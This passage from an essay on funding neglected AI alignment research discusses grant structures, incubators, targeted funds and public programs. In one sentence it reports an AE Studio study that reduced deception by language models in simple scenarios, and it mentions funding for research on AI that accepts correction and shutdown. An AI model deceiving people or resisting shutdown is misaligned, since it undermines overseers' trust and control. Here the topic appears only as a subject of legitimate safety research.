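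Funders also need to justify a grant when they make it, which favors projects with predictable results. A small first grant, with a review after six to twelve months, would let people show the value of an idea that is hard to describe in advance. For example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model's behavior. A model trained on those principles was as capable as one trained on principles Anthropic wrote itself and showed less bias, which few people could have predicted from the proposal.

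AE Studio, a software consultancy, chooses alignment ideas to work on partly because other researchers neglect them. The company argues that the leading agendas may be better than similar approaches but worse than some very different one. Its "neglected approaches" program began with ten ideas, including studying how the brain produces empathy and using brain signals to train AI systems. The company pays for much of the work from its own profits, so the program costs other funders little.

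AE Studio has since tested one of the ten, training language models to represent themselves and others more similarly, and reported less deception in simple scenarios. This is modest evidence, but most neglected ideas have less. Neglect is a weak sign of promise, because people also neglect bad ideas. AE Studio tries to account for this by asking established researchers for criticism.

Incubators give people time to develop their own new research agendas. Refine, which the AI company Conjecture hosted in 2022, did this for conceptual alignment research but ran only once. Tamsin Leake, one of its participants, later founded Orthogonal, a small group with a highly mathematical approach. One unusual agenda from a small cohort would be a reasonable result if it proved useful, but nobody can tell yet whether it will.

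Most incubators concentrate on founding organizations. Halcyon Futures reports 30 launches and $500 million in later funding for them. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million and publishes a list of initiatives it would like to see. Later funding shows that investors and donors liked a project, but it doesn't show whether the project's assumptions were new. An incubator that wanted to diversify research could ask applicants which common assumption their work doesn't depend on, and reserve some places for those with the best answers.

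Small, targeted funds may be the cheapest way to support a neglected agenda that already has a few researchers. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of $16,500 each. A grant of that size can let researchers find out whether an idea deserves more attention, but it can't sustain a research group for long.

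Public programs can help spread research out because government reviewers have less reason to favor work that improves a company's products. The US program AI Forge offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work, and ARIA and the UK's AI Security Institute support larger portfolios. But governments can change direction too, as Britain did in 2025 when it changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute. Several companies also contribute to the Alignment Project, so it is not fully independent financially, even if it chooses projects independently.

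None of these options would take much from the main agendas. One percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026 is about $10 million. If each researcher costs $200,000 a year, that would pay for 50 people. The Arb survey estimated that eight theoretical agendas had only 14 to 73 people in total. Finding 50 people with good ideas, and mentors who could help them, would be harder than funding them.
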